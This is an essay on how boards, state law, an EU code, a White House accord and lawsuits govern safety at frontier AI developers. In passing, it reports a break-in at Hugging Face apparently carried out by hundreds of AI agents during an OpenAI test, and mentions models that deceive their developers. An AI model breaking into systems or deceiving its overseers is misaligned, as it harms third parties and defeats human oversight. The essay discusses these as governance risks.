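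Rivals have mostly copied Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks, which leave management in charge, rather than giving a trust or nonprofit power over their boards. No law requires companies to give up that power, start-up lawyers and investors don't expect it, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 gave others little reason to try it. It is also hard to undo, whereas managers can rewrite a framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

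### What California can enforce

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

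The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). That is very little for these companies. Anthropic's bill for computing power from SpaceX is $1.25 billion a month, or about $1 million every 35 minutes.

Earlier proposals were tougher. Late amendments to SB 53 lowered its maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the first penalty could have been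 $100 million.

The bigger weakness is that each company writes the rules it has to follow, so it can reduce its obligations by promising less. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework seems to be an example. Not For Private Gain found that the framework omits the promise in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. The older document also commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI has not withdrawn the older promises, but it could probably break them without paying a penalty in California.

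SB 53 helps directors mainly by getting them information. It doesn't require a safety committee or give directors a say over releases. Large developers must let employees who work on safety risks report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with directors at least once a quarter, excluding any director accused in a report. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections.

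Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face break-in. A quarterly report to the board could have raised those concerns in time. But quarterly reports are too slow for the final warnings, since less than three weeks passed between the day staff linked suspicious activity to a test and the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

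Even the state might not have learned of the break-in through SB 53's main reporting category for rogue models. The late amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and a loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone. Hundreds of AI agents breaking into another company would not meet that test, although SB 53 has a separate category for models that deceive their developers. Developers must also submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the state keeps these confidential.

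The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further on boards. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Those that follow its safety chapter must assign oversight of the most serious risks to a specific body, such as the supervisory part of the board or another independent council. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act still applies to it.

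The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales. A company with $100 billion in sales could face a $3 billion fine, 3,000 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine that large would get a board's attention even if most members had never thought about AI safety. But the code lets a company decide how much risk is acceptable, and a committee assigned oversight doesn't have to stop anything.

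### What the White House accord asks of directors

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 puts a duty on boards, but only on paper. President Trump signed the two-page document with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

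The committee is supposed to "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the auditors, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. It must also make sure the company fixes any problems they find. The clause does not mention a power to halt training or a release, or any need for members to understand AI.

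*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reported that the companies set dates in early December, after meeting the government's AI task force. They are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments give no date by which the auditors must finish. The commitment on boards is the softest, since *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports only that the companies "aim" to hold a committee meeting to review compliance by the January date.

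Most of the developers could meet the promise by naming a committee they already have.

| Signatory | Existing committee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Few or no staff of its own |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Two members, neither an AI specialist |
| Google (Alphabet) | Risk and Compliance Committee | No stated power to halt a model |
| Meta | Risk and strategy committee, or audit and privacy committee | Zuckerberg's votes decide who stays on the board |
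| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | None publicly known to review models | Musk's votes decide who stays on the board |

The accord could change SpaceX the most, since it may have to create a committee. For the other companies, the useful part is that outside auditors would report directly to the board and could tell directors something that managers had missed or played down.

That depends on the auditor. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and AI auditing has no long-established standards like those for company accounts. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them.

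Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer signed it. Zuckerberg called it a start, and the text leaves open the possibility that the government might one day turn it into law. There is some reason for impatience, because the companies also said in 2023 that their commitments would last until regulation arrived.

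### A safety committee that the law requires

Fan and Nguyen propose that states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up's board to have an AI Safety Committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety from universities, AI laboratories or other companies. The committee would keep up with the technology's risks, consult experts inside and outside the company, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require regular audits.

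Fan and Nguyen take the audit committee as their model. The law generally requires listed American companies to have a committee of independent directors oversee their accounts, and they must disclose whether any of its members is a financial expert. Fan and Nguyen see no reason to treat AI safety as less important than accounting. They also argue that the departure of OpenAI's leading safety researchers in 2024 showed that its special structure wasn't working.

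The American evidence on independent directors gives the proposal some support. But outside directors tended to do badly at companies that were hard to understand, which is a good argument for requiring expertise as well as independence. A rule for every company would also mean that no board had to justify to investors a cost its rivals avoided.

Fan and Nguyen concede that the committee would cost start-ups money they need for building models. Fees for three directors are trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but a ten-person start-up could struggle to recruit three directors. A revenue threshold like SB 53's $500 million would solve this by exempting small companies.

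Finding the experts would be harder. Five frontier developers would need 15 different people, because federal law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. Many of the best candidates work for a developer or own shares in one. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association publish a list of willing researchers. This would help companies find candidates, but investors would run the list, and these directors might have to make decisions that investors dislike.

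Companies could also avoid a state requirement, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to questions about its board, and companies can choose that state. If Delaware required a safety committee, a developer could reincorporate in a state that did not. xAI was first incorporated in Nevada, and SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. The proposal also covers only start-ups, so it would leave out Google and Meta.

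A federal law would close both gaps, but Congress is deadlocked. A stock exchange could require listed companies to have the committee. That rule would cover Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, and OpenAI once it lists. Opponents would probably challenge it in court, as they successfully did with Nasdaq's board diversity rule.

The most serious objection is that the committee would have little power. It would make recommendations to the full board, and Fan and Nguyen describe its work as being for the benefit of shareholders. A compulsory committee would give every developer better-informed directors. But without the OpenAI committee's power to halt releases and its duty to ignore shareholders' financial interests, those directors would be no freer than they are now to choose safety over profit. Lawmakers could also give the committee the powers that OpenAI's has, but founders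 and investors would fight that much harder than a requirement to have a committee.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Without a law, the companies could agree on a common pace, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to delay their products are limiting what customers can buy. A board can delay its own company's model without permission, because acting alone involves no agreement with competitors.

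Good motives may not protect an agreement either. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar public statements are not normally enough to prove an agreement, and the leaders were also entitled to ask the government for a law. But the suit makes it look riskier for a chief executive to say "we will stop if the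 others stop", because that comes closer to inviting an agreement than simply stopping does.

Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, depending on the kind of cooperation. Companies can usually share test methods, warn one another about security flaws and work on technical standards with little legal risk, because none of these activities sets how fast they sell their products. A shared limit on training, such as the stopping point that OpenAI's chief scientist wants, would need legal cover.

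The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported in November that most antitrust experts who answered the business lobby's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, because four or five companies with permission to coordinate could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Companies would learn from guidance which discussions the government considers harmless, but customers could still sue.

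The government may already be informally shielding the companies from competition suits. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, helps to lead the AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The accord also commits the six companies to regular meetings on safety standards. The Commission would look foolish if it sued them over meetings that its own chairman had encouraged. But private plaintiffs could still sue, and they could quote Jensen Huang, who said after the White House meeting that developers were "moving together as one".

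A mandatory rule largely avoids the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. This is one of the better arguments for regulation, even for people who trust the companies' intentions.

### Asking a court to stop them all

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

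Four of the five companies are now defendants in two suits, one accusing them of agreeing to slow down and the other, brought by nonprofits, accusing them of failing to stop. The nonprofits' suit is more ambitious and probably has little chance of succeeding, since a judge would have to halt an industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. An order would bind all five companies, which no board can do, but it wouldn't bind Microsoft or developers in China.

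Suits over harm that has already happened are more likely to succeed. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a proposed class action under a California law against computer intrusion over the Hugging Face break-in. If the plaintiffs win, directors at every developer will have a financial reason to ask how their company isolates its tests.

### What a board can add to a legal minimum

A law that binds every developer makes a board with safety powers more useful, partly because directors have a stronger duty to prevent lawbreaking than to prevent harm in general. Delaware courts can hold directors liable for making no good-faith effort to monitor whether the company obeys the laws most central to its business, or for knowingly ignoring warnings that it does not.

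The best-known example involves Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit against the directors go ahead because the complaint suggested that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. Regulators had found problems at the company's plants for years, but management had not told the board.

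SB 53 brings AI developers closer to Blue Bell's position. Since the start of 2026, a developer that ignores its own safety framework breaks the law and not just a promise, so its directors would find it harder to defend never having asked about the framework. This gives directors only a limited incentive to ask, because these cases are hard to win and shareholders have little reason to bring one unless the company has lost money.

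A board can also act when no rule applies. Regulators mostly learn about a model after its developer has tested it, and incident reports come after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice formally asked for a delay before a release, and nothing public suggests that a law required it to. Lawmakers can't write a rule for every unexpected test result, so someone has to decide whether a result justifies waiting, preferably someone other than the executive who promised customers a launch date.

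A legal minimum would also reduce how far a cautious company falls behind its competitors. Suppose every developer had to spend six weeks testing a new model before release. A board that wanted eight weeks would put its company two weeks behind competitors that did only the minimum. Without the law, competitors could skip the testing, and an eight-week test would put the company eight weeks behind. Neither SB 53 nor the White House accord sets a minimum testing period, so for now a careful board has to accept the whole delay.
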